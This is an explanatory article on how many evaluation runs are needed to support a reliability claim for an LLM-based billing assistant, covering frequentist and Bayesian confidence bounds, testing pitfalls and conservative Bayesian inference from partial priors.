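# How many evaluation runs support a reliability claim for an LLM-based system: conservative Bayesian inference and its assumptions

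## What a reliability claim about an LLM-based system states

Conservative Bayesian inference is a statistical method for judging how rarely a system fails. Software reliability researchers developed it for safety-critical programs, where an assessor often has a record of tests with few or no failures and can justify only a few prior beliefs. The method gives the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with the tests and those beliefs. Reliability targets in that field can be strict. For example, the protection system software at the Sizewell B nuclear power station had to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000 (Littlewood, 2000, *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*). Organisations that deploy systems built on large language models (LLMs) usually have milder targets but the same difficulty. They have run the system a few hundred times, have seen few failures, and want to state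 how often it will fail in use. The number of runs they need depends on the exact claim they want to make.

### The claim in full

Take a company whose assistant answers customers' questions about their bills. The assistant is retrieval-augmented: a search step fetches passages from the company's policy documents and puts them into the model's prompt, next to a summary of the customer's account. It can recommend that a member of staff take over, but it cannot change anything in the account. The example follows one by Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, with a stricter limit. The company would like to say that at most one conversation in a hundred goes seriously wrong. Written out, the claim is longer:

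> For customers who contact billing support by chat, with the mix of requests expected over the next three months, the probability that one conversation with version 7 of the assistant ends in a serious failure is at most 1%. The confidence in this statement is 95%.

The unit is one conversation. Reliability engineers call such a unit a demand, meaning one bounded piece of use that succeeds or fails. In Zhao's version, a conversation starts with a new request and ends when the assistant answers adequately or hands over to staff, the customer gives up, or the conversation reaches a turn limit. The company must decide beforehand whether a hand-over counts as a success and what the assistant remembers from earlier conversations. Otherwise, two assessors could count different numbers of failures in the same log. Other systems need different units. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) assesses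 workflows of several LLM agents and treats one complete input to the workflow as the demand.

A serious failure here means giving materially wrong advice about a bill, disclosing private account data, or telling a customer that a dispute is resolved when it is not. A clumsy sentence does not count. A run is one execution of the assistant on one test demand, and a judge must decide whether each run contains a serious failure. The judge, called the oracle in testing papers, may be a person, a rule or another model. Judges make mistakes, which changes the required number of runs, but for now we assume that the judge is always right.

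"Version 7" means a fixed configuration: the model's weights, the system prompt, the decoding settings (which govern how randomly the model picks each next word), the retrieval index and the filters. Zhao also includes caching and request routing. If the company changes any of these, its tests were run on a system it no longer uses. The claim also excludes attackers, who choose inputs because they make the assistant fail. The mix of requests from ordinary customers can't be used to estimate the risk of such failures, and Zhao leaves security to a separate argument.

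The 1% is the target bound, written *b*, on the probability of failure. The 95% describes the strength of the evidence.

### The failure probability

The failure probability is the probability that the system fails on a demand drawn at random from its intended use. Software reliability papers call it the probability of failure on demand, or pfd. "Intended use" has a technical name too, the operational profile: the probability distribution of the demands and conditions that the system meets in use. With $P(x)$ for the share of demand $x$ in that profile, and $q(x)$ for the probability that the assistant fails when it runs once on $x$,

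$$\text{pfd} = \sum_x P(x)\,q(x).$$

For a program that always gives the same output for the same input, $q(x)$ is either 0 or 1, and the sum is the share of use that falls on failing inputs, which is the form Zhao gives. An LLM normally samples its output at random, so the same request can succeed on one run and fail on another, and $q(x)$ can lie anywhere from 0 to 1. The pfd therefore averages over both the customers' requests and the model's randomness.

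Suppose 70% of customers want an invoice explained, and the assistant fails seriously in 0.2% of these conversations. Another 25% dispute a charge (1% failures), and the remaining 5% changed their contract in the middle of a month (10% failures). The pfd is the weighted average, 0.14% + 0.25% + 0.5% = 0.89%, so the claim is true. If the company then reforms its tariffs, and contract changes rise to 15% of conversations while invoice questions fall to 60%, the pfd becomes 1.87% even though the assistant has not changed.

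The reliability inferred for a real model also depends on the assumed mix of tasks. In a case Zhao recounts from *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another, and changing only the assumed mix of the two tasks substantially changed the inferred reliability. No company can assign a probability to every possible conversation, so *More Agents, More Reliable?* groups demands into subdomains by features that predict difficulty, such as the type of task and the evidence available, and gives each group a probability.

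Evaluation researchers outside the reliability tradition separate the same two sources of variation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance of an evaluation score into a part that comes from which questions the evaluator drew and a part that comes from the model's inconsistency on a given question. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement by the US standards institute, describes a group of LLMs that averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments are logically valid. On the table problems, the models were more consistent across attempts at the same question but differed more between questions. The split makes no difference to the pfd as long as every run uses a freshly drawn demand, because each run then fails with probability pfd whatever the source of variation. It matters when testers run the same inputs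 repeatedly.

A reliability claim about a model needs probabilities even when the model's randomness is switched off. Reliability engineers have argued about the same issue in ordinary software for decades, partly because their vocabulary contrasts "random" hardware failures with "systematic" failures from design faults. Littlewood considers the contrast very misleading. "Systematic" means that a program that failed on an input will fail again when exactly the same circumstances return, but when they will return is still uncertain. *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1997), written for the European Space Agency, attributes the uncertainty to not knowing which inputs make the program fail or which inputs will arrive. Both are still unknown when a model always picks the most probable next word.

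### Confidence in a bound

The pfd is a property of the assistant and its users, and no test can measure it exactly. Confidence describes how well the evidence supports a bound on the pfd. A bound without a confidence level is nearly worthless because, as Littlewood and Strigini point out, a supplier could claim any reliability after hardly any tests if it also declared a correspondingly low confidence.

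Suppose the company draws 100 conversations from the operational profile, runs them independently, and sees no serious failure. It can turn this result into a confidence in two ways, and the two confidences mean different things.

The frequentist (or classical) approach calculates how likely a bad system would be to produce such a good record. If the pfd were exactly 1%, the chance of 100 clean runs would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 37%, and for any higher pfd it would be smaller. The company may therefore state with 63% confidence that the pfd is at most 1%. The 63% is a property of the test procedure, which would detect a system worse than the bound at least 63% of the time. People routinely misread it as the probability that this particular assistant meets the bound. Littlewood and Strigini also object that the procedure ignores what the assessor already knows. They imagine two components with the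 same target, one small and simple and built by a competent team, the other large and built by a company notorious for poor quality. The same number of clean tests gives the same confidence in both, which seems wrong.

The Bayesian approach gives a probability that the claim is true, but it requires a prior, a probability distribution that describes the assessor's belief about the pfd before the tests. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each possible pfd by the chance that this pfd would have produced the observed results, then rescales the products so that they add up to one. This gives the posterior, her belief after the tests. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the assistant's pfd is either 0.5%, which makes the claim true, or 3%, which makes it false, and the assessor thinks both are equally likely.

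| Possible pfd | Prior | Chance of 100 clean runs | Prior × chance | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.50 | 0.606 | 0.303 | 0.93 |
| 3% | 0.50 | 0.048 | 0.024 | 0.07 |

The Bayesian confidence in the 1% bound is 93%. A more sceptical colleague, who gave the good case a prior probability of only 0.20, gets 76% from the same 100 conversations. The confidences of 63%, 76% and 93% therefore all come from one test record, without a mistake in any of them.

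The result then depends on where the prior comes from. Littlewood and Strigini suggest basing it on the measured reliabilities of similar programs developed under similar conditions and, if the customer and supplier cannot agree, using the more pessimistic of their two priors. A company with its first support assistant is unlikely to have such measurements. It may still be able to defend one or two statements about the pfd, and conservative Bayesian inference works from those.

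A posterior probability of 95% that the pfd is at most 1% leaves a 5% probability that it is higher, without limiting how much higher. The assessor therefore cannot calculate the probability that the next conversation fails from this statement alone. She can calculate it from the table, where the pfd is 3% in the bad case, as 0.93 × 0.5% + 0.07 × 3%, or about 0.7%.

### Testing to find faults and testing to estimate reliability

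The calculations above assume that test conversations arrive in the same proportions as real ones. Much testing deliberately uses different proportions. In *Comparing the Effectiveness of Testing Methods in Improving Programs*, Pizza and Strigini call testing "operational" when testers choose cases according to their probability in actual use, and "debug" when they look for cases likely to fail. Zhao compares debug testing to driving lessons, where the instructor repeats the manoeuvres the learner is bad at, and operational testing to the driving test, where the examiner wants to see something like ordinary driving.

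Debug testing is the right way to find particular faults, but the number of faults found is a poor measure of reliability. The classic evidence is a 1984 analysis by E. N. Adams of problem reports from nine large IBM software products, which Littlewood reproduces. Adams sorted the faults into eight classes by the average running time before each would cause a failure. In every product, between 31% and 34% of the faults fell into the class that caused failures least often, with an average of 60,000 months (5,000 years) per failure. A fault in the most troublesome class caused a failure about every 19 months, and this class held at most 1.1% of any product's faults. One such fault causes as many failures as about 3,000 of the 5,000-year faults. Zhao similarly calculates that removing a hundred 5,000-year faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, whereas removing a single five-year fault prevents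 0.2.

Suppose a team spends a week asking the support assistant trick questions, provokes 40 serious failures in 200 conversations, and repairs every cause. The 20% failure rate in these tests was not the pfd, because customers do not behave like the team. Without knowing how often customers ask such questions, the team cannot tell how far the repairs lowered the pfd, even if the assistant then handles the same 200 conversations without failure. Testers can use results from debug testing in an estimate if they know how much they over-sampled each kind of case and reweight the results to correct for it, but, as Zhao notes, no weighting makes up for kinds of conversation that they never tried.

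Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, are mostly closer to debug testing, since their designers often choose tasks for being hard. A model's benchmark score does not support the company's claim. The tasks are not a sample of billing conversations, and the score is for a model, whereas the claim is about a model together with a prompt, an index and filters. A reliability claim also depends on what counts as a failure. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) object that mean success rates treat a harmless formatting error and a deleted file alike. They tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. They use "reliability" for a broader set of properties than the pfd, such as behaving the same way on repeated attempts.

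Error bars on a benchmark score only partly support a claim about reliability in use. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues distinguish a score that describes the questions asked from an inference about future inputs, and NIST similarly separates accuracy on a benchmark from accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. Accuracy on that wider universe is more useful to know and has wider intervals, but questions similar to those in the benchmark are not necessarily similar to those our customers ask. Zhao does accept a benchmark as evidence if its sampling matches the intended use or if someone has properly argued for the connection.

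### Zhao's billing-dispute record

Zhao's article is a recent attempt to apply this older discipline to LLMs. Zhao argues that reliability is a property of a service together with its users, and sets out what a decision record for such a service should contain. The example record concerns one conversation about a billing dispute. Failures are graded by severity, and only those of grade 3 or higher count. The company accepts the service only if the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on the probability of such a failure is below 2.5%. The analysis estimates this probability at 1.8%, with an upper bound of 2.9%.

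The estimate is below the 2.5% limit but the bound is above it, so the evidence neither supports acceptance nor proves that the service's true failure rate is above the limit. The true rate may well be 1.8%, and a longer test might show this. Zhao gives no test size, but about 12 failures in 670 conversations would produce this estimate and bound if the runs were independent and the judge were perfect. The same record would not support acceptance under the running example's 1% limit, because the estimate exceeds 1%.

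The figures are invented to illustrate the decision rule and do not describe a deployed service. The article is a research agenda that proposes six strands of work, including learning the operational profile, calibrating the judge and modelling dependence between conversations. It lists conservative Bayesian methods among the candidates for the final inference. Zhao says that nobody has yet validated the framework as a whole.

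## How many failure-free runs are needed if runs are independent

A hundred clean conversations gave the company 63% confidence that at most 1% of conversations end in a serious failure. It needs 299 clean conversations in total to reach 95%. That number is correct only if the company draws every test conversation from the operational profile, run outcomes are independent, and the judge never errs. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) make similar assumptions for the same kind of calculation in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*. They add that any doubt about the assumptions lowers the confidence by an amount that is generally hard to work out.

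### From the bound to the number of runs

Suppose the pfd is exactly *b*. One run then succeeds with probability 1 − *b*, and *n* independent runs all succeed with probability (1 − *b*)ⁿ. A system worse than *b* has a smaller chance of a clean record. The company wants a test that such a system would pass at most 5% of the time, so it needs

$$(1-b)^n \le 0.05, \qquad\text{which means}\qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-b)}.$$

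To support a 1% bound on the failure probability with 95% confidence, the number of failure-free runs must be at least ln(0.05)/ln(0.99) = 298.07, which rounds up to 299. For 99% confidence, 0.01 replaces 0.05.

| Target bound | Clean runs for 95% confidence | Clean runs for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

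A bound on the failure probability that is ten times stricter requires about ten times as many failure-free runs. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% requires only about 50% more.

The 95% column is close to 3 divided by the bound. For small *b*, ln(1 − *b*) is nearly −*b*, and ln 0.05 is nearly −3, so *n* ≈ 3/*b*, and *n* clean runs support a bound of about 3/*n*. For 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6. Statisticians call the 95% version the rule of three, and it is well known in medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who had never seen a particular complication and were inclined to report its rate as zero. Theρ recommendation was for series of more than 30 patients.

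The same arithmetic now appears in work on LLMs. In *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026), LLMs translated written requests into a modelling language for engineers and revised the result until it conformed to the language's rules. This succeeded in all 604 cases. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.497% on the failure probability, and the exact calculation gives 0.495%. The bound applies to cases drawn from the study's mix of four model back ends. Someone who deploys only one of the four has fewer than 604 relevant runs and therefore a weaker bound.

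### Why a uniform prior saves one run

*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes a reactor protection system that was required to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The plan was to test it on 5,000 simulated demands and accept no failures. The table's figure of 4,603 failure-free demands would have been enough for 99% confidence. A Bayesian calculation with a uniform prior, which treats every pfd between 0 and 1 as equally likely, gives 4,602.

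The difference comes from the starting point. After *n* clean runs, the posterior density is proportional to (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* stands for the possible values of the pfd. The share of it that lies below the bound is

$$P(\text{pfd} \le b) = 1-(1-b)^{n+1}.$$

The frequentist confidence is the same expression with *n* in place of *n* + 1, so it always takes one more clean run to reach the same value as the Bayesian probability. For example, the uniform prior gives the claim a probability of *b* before any testing, whereas the frequentist confidence reaches *b* after one clean run. Littlewood and Wright prove that the difference is still exactly one run when the record contains failures.

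The choice between the two approaches can matter, because their agreement depends on this particular prior. The prior is an odd thing to believe, since it gives a 50% probability to the assistant failing in more than half of its conversations. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows that other priors with an equal claim to being "noninformative" give very different answers when no failures have occurred. One common alternative, the Jeffreys prior, concentrates probability on failure rates near 0 and near 1. A clean record all but rules out the rates near 1, and most of the remaining probability is close to 0. With that prior, the company would reach its 95% after about 190 clean conversations, without having put any more knowledge into the calculation.

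Winkler and colleagues would rather have the analyst use a prior that reflects what she really believes. Their example is a new X-ray contrast agent that had caused no serious reaction in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the rate of such reactions. The old agent caused them in 0.15% of patients, and a prior built around that figure lowers the bound to 0.11%, mostly because of the information in the prior. A company with its first support assistant has no earlier system's failure rate on which to base such a prior.

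They also warn against treating the upper bound as a cautious estimate in every calculation. One author's newborn daughter tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder in a screening programme with about 13,000 correct negatives and no earlier positive. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.023% for the false-positive rate. With that value, the probability that the baby had the disorder is 1.8%, compared with 5.3% using the average from the paper's posterior. The upper bound therefore makes the alarm easier to dismiss. Similarly, a company that uses an LLM to flag fraud could dismiss flags too readily if it used a pessimistic false-alarm rate to decide which ones to investigate.

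### What a clean record predicts

The company may be less interested in a bound than in what next week's customers will experience. With a uniform prior, the probability that the next *m* conversations are all free of serious failures is the average of (1 − *p*)ᵐ over the posterior:

$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^m\,(n+1)(1-p)^n\,dp = \frac{n+1}{n+m+1}.$$

After 299 clean runs, the next conversation fails with probability 1/301, or 0.33%. The probability of another 299 without a failure is 300/599, just over one half. If the assistant handles 1,000 conversations a week, the probability of a clean first week is 23%. To raise that to 90%, the company would need 8,999 clean test runs, about nine times the number of conversations in that week.

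All of this is consistent with the 1% claim, which permits an average of ten serious failures in a week of 1,000 conversations, but a manager who hears "95% confident" may well expect fewer. Littlewood and Wright argue that safety-critical requirements should be written as a probability of surviving a stated number of demands, since a bound on the failure rate does not by itself give that probability. In their reactor example, 4,602 clean demands give a 99% probability of surviving the next 46 and an 82% probability of surviving the next 1,000. A billing assistant will certainly make some mistakes over its lifetime, so a bound on the rate seems to me the more natural target. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) works out the lowest survival probability compatible with a partial prior, and also formulates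 a version that tolerates a limited number of future failures.

### The 1993 arguments about very high reliability

Civil aircraft were required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) examined how far failure-free testing could support such a claim. For a system that runs continuously, and an observer with no prior knowledge, the probability of surviving a further time *t* after a failure-free test of length *t*₀ is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). The system has an even chance of surviving as long again as it was tested, so an even chance of lasting a billion hours requires a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years.

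Someone who does have prior knowledge needs less testing, but then the conclusion comes almost entirely from the prior. Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer who wants to conclude, after 1,000 failure-free hours, that the system has a 50% chance of lasting a million hours. With one prior that is just strong enough to support that conclusion, she already gave the system a 46% chance before the test began, so the 1,000 hours added only four percentage points.

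The same formula can be used to check whether a good development process could justify such a strong prior. If a method has produced *n* sufficiently reliable products in *n* attempts, and the observer started with a uniform prior on its success rate, the next product will also be sufficiently reliable with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten successes give 92%, well short of near-certainty, and few methods have ten documented successes of this kind. *Reliability Prediction of a Software Product Using Testing Data from other Products* (Littlewood and Wright, 1996) attributes the limit to a shortage of evidence, which better statistical models would not make up for.

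Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) by calculating how long a tester would have to wait to see one failure. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight has a mean time to failure of ten billion hours, or about 1.1 million years. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, the first failure would still take 114 years on average.

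Butler and Finelli allowed for an exception that matters a good deal for LLMs. Testing takes less time if a system rarely receives inputs in use and testers can run each input quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, the 1.1 million years fall to 32 years for a system that receives one input per hour, and to 16 days for one that receives one per month. They set such cases aside because flight software receives ten or more inputs a second. A support assistant is much closer to the exception, because its conversations are separate and testers can simulate many at once without waiting for customers. If a simulated conversation costs ten cents, the 29,956 runs for a 0.01% claim cost about $3,000.

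Cheaper tasks allow more runs. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) gives an upper bound of 5.3 failures per million for a model that never failed on a family of templated problems. At 95% confidence, that bound requires at least 565,000 failure-free runs. For safety benchmarks, Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, assumes that a feasible test has at most 100,000 prompts. On that assumption, if a harm rate *p* is below about 14 in a million, no failure-free result can halve the odds that the rate is *p* rather than half of *p*. The formula is right, but the limit on prompts is a judgement about cost. Half a million runs are evidently affordable for some tasks, but less so when each run is a long conversation that an expert has to read.

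Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, say that the limit on the reliability that testing can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much testing its owner can pay for. Others often credit them with a fixed limit of about 1 failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, but they did not claim one. They also observe that faster computers had made very long tests practical. Doubts about the judge and the software that feeds in the tests then matter more than the number of runs.

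### How often a good system fails the test

The calculation so far addresses the customer's concern that a bad assistant will pass, but not the developer's concern that a good one will fail. Butler and Finelli use the standard names for the probabilities of these two errors, consumer's risk and producer's risk. The 299-run test holds the consumer's risk at 5% but does not limit the producer's risk.

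| True pfd | Chance of 299 clean runs |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 5% |
| 0.5% | 22% |
| 0.1% | 74% |
| 0.035% | 90% |
| 0.01% | 97% |

An assistant with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half what the claim allows, fails the test 78% of the time. The assistant whose pfd came out at 0.89% also satisfies the claim, but would pass only 7% of the time. For a 90% chance of passing, the true failure rate has to be about 1/28 of the bound. Raising the confidence level lowers the chance of passing further, so the 0.5% assistant would pass the 459-run test only 10% of the time.

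A failed test is therefore weak evidence that the claim is false. A test with no failures does not sharply distinguish between similar failure rates either. The assistant with a 0.5% failure rate is about 4.5 times as likely to pass as one with a 1% rate, so a pass multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by about 4.5. According to Kaur, multiplying those odds by ten takes 458 prompts without a failure. A developer who expects a failure rate only slightly below the bound should plan a longer test that allows a few failures.

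### Starting again and stopping when it suits

If the assistant fails on run 120, the company might blame bad luck and start again from zero. An assistant with a true failure rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing each attempt and a 22% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. Littlewood and Wright make the same point about the reactor test, which the system will eventually pass if the testers repeat it often enough, whatever its failure probability and even if no one repairs anything.

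If the company restarts the count after each failure, an assistant that fails in 1% of conversations produces 299 clean ones in a row after about 1,900 runs on average. An assistant that fails in 2%, twice what the claim allows, needs about 21,000. Neither takes long with automated runs. A reader can't tell the final series from one that was clean on the first attempt unless the company discloses the earlier failures. If the company repairs the assistant between attempts, it is testing a new version, but the old version's failures are still a reason for caution about the team and the task.

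A less obvious form of retesting happens when a company tries several prompts and keeps whichever passes. If ten variants each have a true failure rate of 1% and each is tested on its own 299 conversations, there is a 40% chance that at least one shows no failures. The remedy is to choose a prompt first and then test it on new cases. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, do this for agents whose work people partly review. They use one set of cases to choose which results go to a human, freeze that policy, and then judge the combined system on cases not used in the choice.

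Changing the length of a test partway through also changes the confidence, because frequentist confidence depends on the whole procedure, including the rule for when to stop. If a company decides in advance to permit one failure, it needs 473 runs to support the 1% claim with 95% confidence. If it instead plans for 299 failure-free runs, sees one failure, and only then extends the test to 473 runs, an assistant with a failure rate of exactly 1% can pass in two ways. It has a 5.0% chance of passing the first 299 runs without a failure and a 2.6% chance of passing after the extension, so the confidence is about 92%. Each further extension lowers it again.

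Stopping early or late can distort a frequentist result but not a Bayesian posterior, which, for a given prior, depends only on how many runs there were and how many failed. The assessor still has to count every run, because discarding an unsuccessful attempt invalidates either kind of result.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) suggests sampling each prompt only until the estimated failure probability stabilises, which took about 20 to 50 samples in its experiments. This may be sensible for prompts that fail fairly often, but it is misleading for rare failures, because the estimate stays at zero, and so looks stable, until a run fails. A system with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 60% chance of completing 50 runs without a failure, yet 50 clean runs support an upper bound of only 5.8% on the failure rate.

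The order of the runs can also cause problems. The reactor's testers ran their demands in batches, one type of scenario at a time, because it was convenient. Littlewood and Wright point out that such a test can't be judged until it is complete. If our company starts with the invoice questions, which make up 70% of its conversations, roughly the first 209 runs include none of the contract changes on which the assistant fails most.

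## What can be claimed from a partial prior belief

A prior can contain much more information than the person who chose it intended. Kristiansen, Natvig and Holone recount an example in *A Component-based Approach for Assessing Reliability of Compound Software*, in which an assessor wants 99% confidence that a software component fails on at most 1 demand in 10,000. The classical method requires about 46,050 runs without a failure. A Bayesian test requires only 6,831, even though the assessor initially gives the bound a probability of just 1%. Cukic, Gunel and colleagues, who helped develop this kind of test, present it as a way to make certification affordable even for systems that had seemed impossible to certify.

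The odd result that a sceptic needs much less evidence than someone with no stated opinion comes from how the test distributes her doubt. It spreads 1% of her belief evenly over failure probabilities up to 0.0001, and the other 99% evenly from there to 1, which is certain failure. This puts about half of her belief on components that fail more often than they work. It puts less than 0.1% on failure probabilities between 0.0001 and 0.001, where a component that narrowly misses the target would be.

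A few clean runs rule out components that fail very often, which removes much of the doubt. After 100 clean runs, the probability that the component meets the bound has risen from 1% to 51%, yet a component with ten times the permitted failure rate would have a 90% chance of passing all 100. After 6,831 clean runs the probability reaches 99%, but a component that fails twice as often as permitted would still have about a one in four chance of passing them all.

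Kristiansen and colleagues conclude that this pair of uniform priors is not conservative, and that more realistic priors raise the count considerably. They attribute the lower count to the prior, not to the Bayesian method. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, describe more generally how a prior that looks very pessimistic before testing can lead to optimistic conclusions afterwards, if the doubt is about possibilities that testing quickly rules out.

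### The least favourable prior

According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), a full prior should express all of an assessor's beliefs and nothing else. Our company can't write one down for its first support assistant, but it may be able to defend a partial prior, which is a single statement such as "we are 50% confident that at most 0.5% of conversations end in a serious failure". Infinitely many full priors are consistent with that statement, and they differ in every other respect.

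Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) applies Bayes' rule to every one of these priors and reports the least favourable result. If the company wants the probability that its claim is true after *n* clean runs, CBI looks for

$$\min_{F}\ \frac{\int_0^b (1-p)^n\,dF(p)}{\int_0^1 (1-p)^n\,dF(p)},$$

where *F* ranges over all priors that satisfy the partial prior. The numerator is the weight of the failure probabilities that make the claim true, after the clean record has reduced each of them, and the denominator is the total weight. (Strictly, some of these minima are limits that the priors approach without reaching.) An assessor who cares about a different quantity, such as the probability that the next conversation fails, replaces the fraction with that quantity.

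Salako and Muhammad prove that if the partial prior gives probabilities for intervals of the pfd, the search can be limited to priors that put each interval's probability on a single point. The remaining problem is where to put the point in each interval, and in simple cases common sense is enough to solve it.

### Sizewell B and the chance of failure on the next demand

Bishop and colleagues introduced the method with a question from the licensing of Sizewell B in the early 1990s. The plant's protection software was originally required to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, but the industry's experts could not agree that the evidence supported this with enough confidence. A review of the whole plant's safety case then showed that 1 failure in 1,000 demands was acceptable, partly because a stronger reliability claim was possible for a simpler backup system built in hardware. The regulators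 accepted the revised figure on the strength of the production process and extensive analysis of the code, and the statistical tests that supported it were done after the plant was licensed.

Bishop and colleagues recall that the reasoning at one stage seemed to be that, if we are reasonably confident in 1 in 10,000, a claim of 1 in 1,000 is cautious enough to treat as true in the plant's safety calculations. They set out to check whether such an argument can work.

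Suppose an expert has confidence 1 − *x* that the pfd is at most *y*, and will say nothing more. The plant's calculation needs the probability that the software fails on the next demand, which is the average of the pfd over her beliefs. This average is largest when each part of her belief sits as high as her statement allows. The part 1 − *x* then sits at *y*, and the remaining *x* sits at 1, certain failure:

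$$(1-x)\,y + x\cdot 1 = x + y - xy.$$

The formula gives a pessimistic result because it treats all of her doubt as probability of failure. To claim a failure probability of 1 in 1,000, she would need 99.91% confidence that the true figure is no higher than 1 in 10,000. With 99% confidence in that bound, she could claim only about 1 in 100. The Sizewell argument therefore fails if it rests on prior belief alone.

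Clean runs improve matters quickly. A system that always fails can't produce a single success, so the worst prior can no longer put *x* at 1. Bishop and colleagues prove that it still has two points, *y* and some higher value *z*, and that the average after *n* clean runs is at most the largest value, over *z*, of

$$y + (z-y)\cdot\frac{x\,(1-z)^n}{x\,(1-z)^n + (1-x)\,(1-y)^n}.$$

The fraction is the probability that the expert still gives to *z* after the clean runs. The worst *z* is a compromise. If it is far above *y*, the clean record has nearly ruled it out, and if it is close to *y*, it hardly raises the average. As *n* grows, the worst *z* moves down towards *y*. Bishop and colleagues give these values for an expert who believes in a pfd of at most 0.0005:

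| Clean runs | 90% prior confidence | 95% prior confidence | 99% prior confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10045 | 0.050475 | 0.010495 |
| 10 | 0.004235 | 0.002307 | 0.000852 |
| 50 | 0.001278 | 0.000876 | 0.000573 |
| 100 | 0.000891 | 0.000689 | 0.000537 |
| 1,000 | 0.000539 | 0.000519 | 0.000504 |

Suppose the billing company is 95% confident, before any testing, that at most 1% of conversations end in a serious failure. Here *y* is 1% and *x* is 5%, so the next conversation fails with probability at most 5.95%. This limit falls to 1.18% after 10 clean runs and to about 1.02% after 100, where *z* is 2%. Most of the improvement comes from the first few runs, which exclude an assistant that nearly always fails. The partial prior allowed for that possibility, though probably nobody at the company took it seriously.

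The limit never falls below 1%, however long the assistant runs without failure, because the worst prior keeps the whole 95% probability at exactly 1%. Bishop and colleagues admit that this is too conservative to represent a real expert, who would believe in smaller and smaller values as the run without failure grew longer. The expert could add a second statement about some much smaller pfd, but people are very poor at judging the extreme tails of a distribution. Bishop and colleagues think experts would be more comfortable stating that the system may have no faults at all.

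### Belief that there are no faults

A fault-free program has a pfd of exactly 0, so each run without failure makes fault-freeness more probable relative to any other possibility. For the expert with 95% confidence that the pfd is at most 0.0005, the worst-case average in the table is 0.000519 after 1,000 demands without failure. That average falls to 0.000433 if 10 of her 95 percentage points are belief in fault-freeness, to 0.000189 if 50 are, and to 0.000027 if 90 are.

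Strigini and Povyakalo drop the statement about *y* and keep only the probability of fault-freeness. Suppose this probability is 50%, and a fleet of cars that uses the software has had a year without failures. The probability of another such year is then at least 83%, however the other 50% is distributed over possible failure rates. If one instead spreads that 50% uniformly over probabilities of failure per demand between 0 and 1, 100 failure-free demands appear to give a 99.5% chance of 100 more. Most of this apparent assurance again comes from the uniform prior.

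A single failure removes this support because it proves that the software is not fault-free, and nothing else in the partial prior limits how bad the software may be. Strigini and Povyakalo regard this fragility as an advantage. When a product that people thought practically immune to design faults fails, its owners normally take it out of service, look for the cause, and stop relying on the old argument.

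Their evidence for fault-freeness would be a series of similar products from the same process that all proved fault-free, or verification steps known to catch a high percentage of faults. The company probably could not offer either for its assistant. To be fault-free, an LLM that samples its answers would need a zero chance of serious failure on every request a customer might type. A belief in fault-freeness might be reasonable for a small piece of ordinary code next to the model, such as the check that stops the assistant from opening another customer's account. For the assistant as a whole, the company needs a belief that the failure rate is low but not zero.

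### Worst-case confidence in the 1% claim

The company wants to claim a 95% probability that the pfd is at most a bound, *b* = 1%. Let *t* be its prior confidence that the pfd is at most *e*, where *e* is smaller than *b*. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) solves this problem, and for clean records the solution takes three steps.

The partial prior does not say how much of the remaining belief, 1 − *t*, lies between *e* and *b*. Any belief there supports the claim, so the worst prior puts none there and moves it all above *b*. Next, the belief above *b* should survive the clean runs as well as possible, so it goes immediately above *b*, where a clean record is most likely. Finally, the belief *t* should survive as badly as possible, so it goes to the top of its range, at *e*. Bayes' rule then gives the worst-case confidence:

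$$P(\text{pfd}\le b \mid n \text{ clean runs}) \ \ge\ \frac{t(1-e)^n}{t(1-e)^n + (1-t)(1-b)^n}.$$

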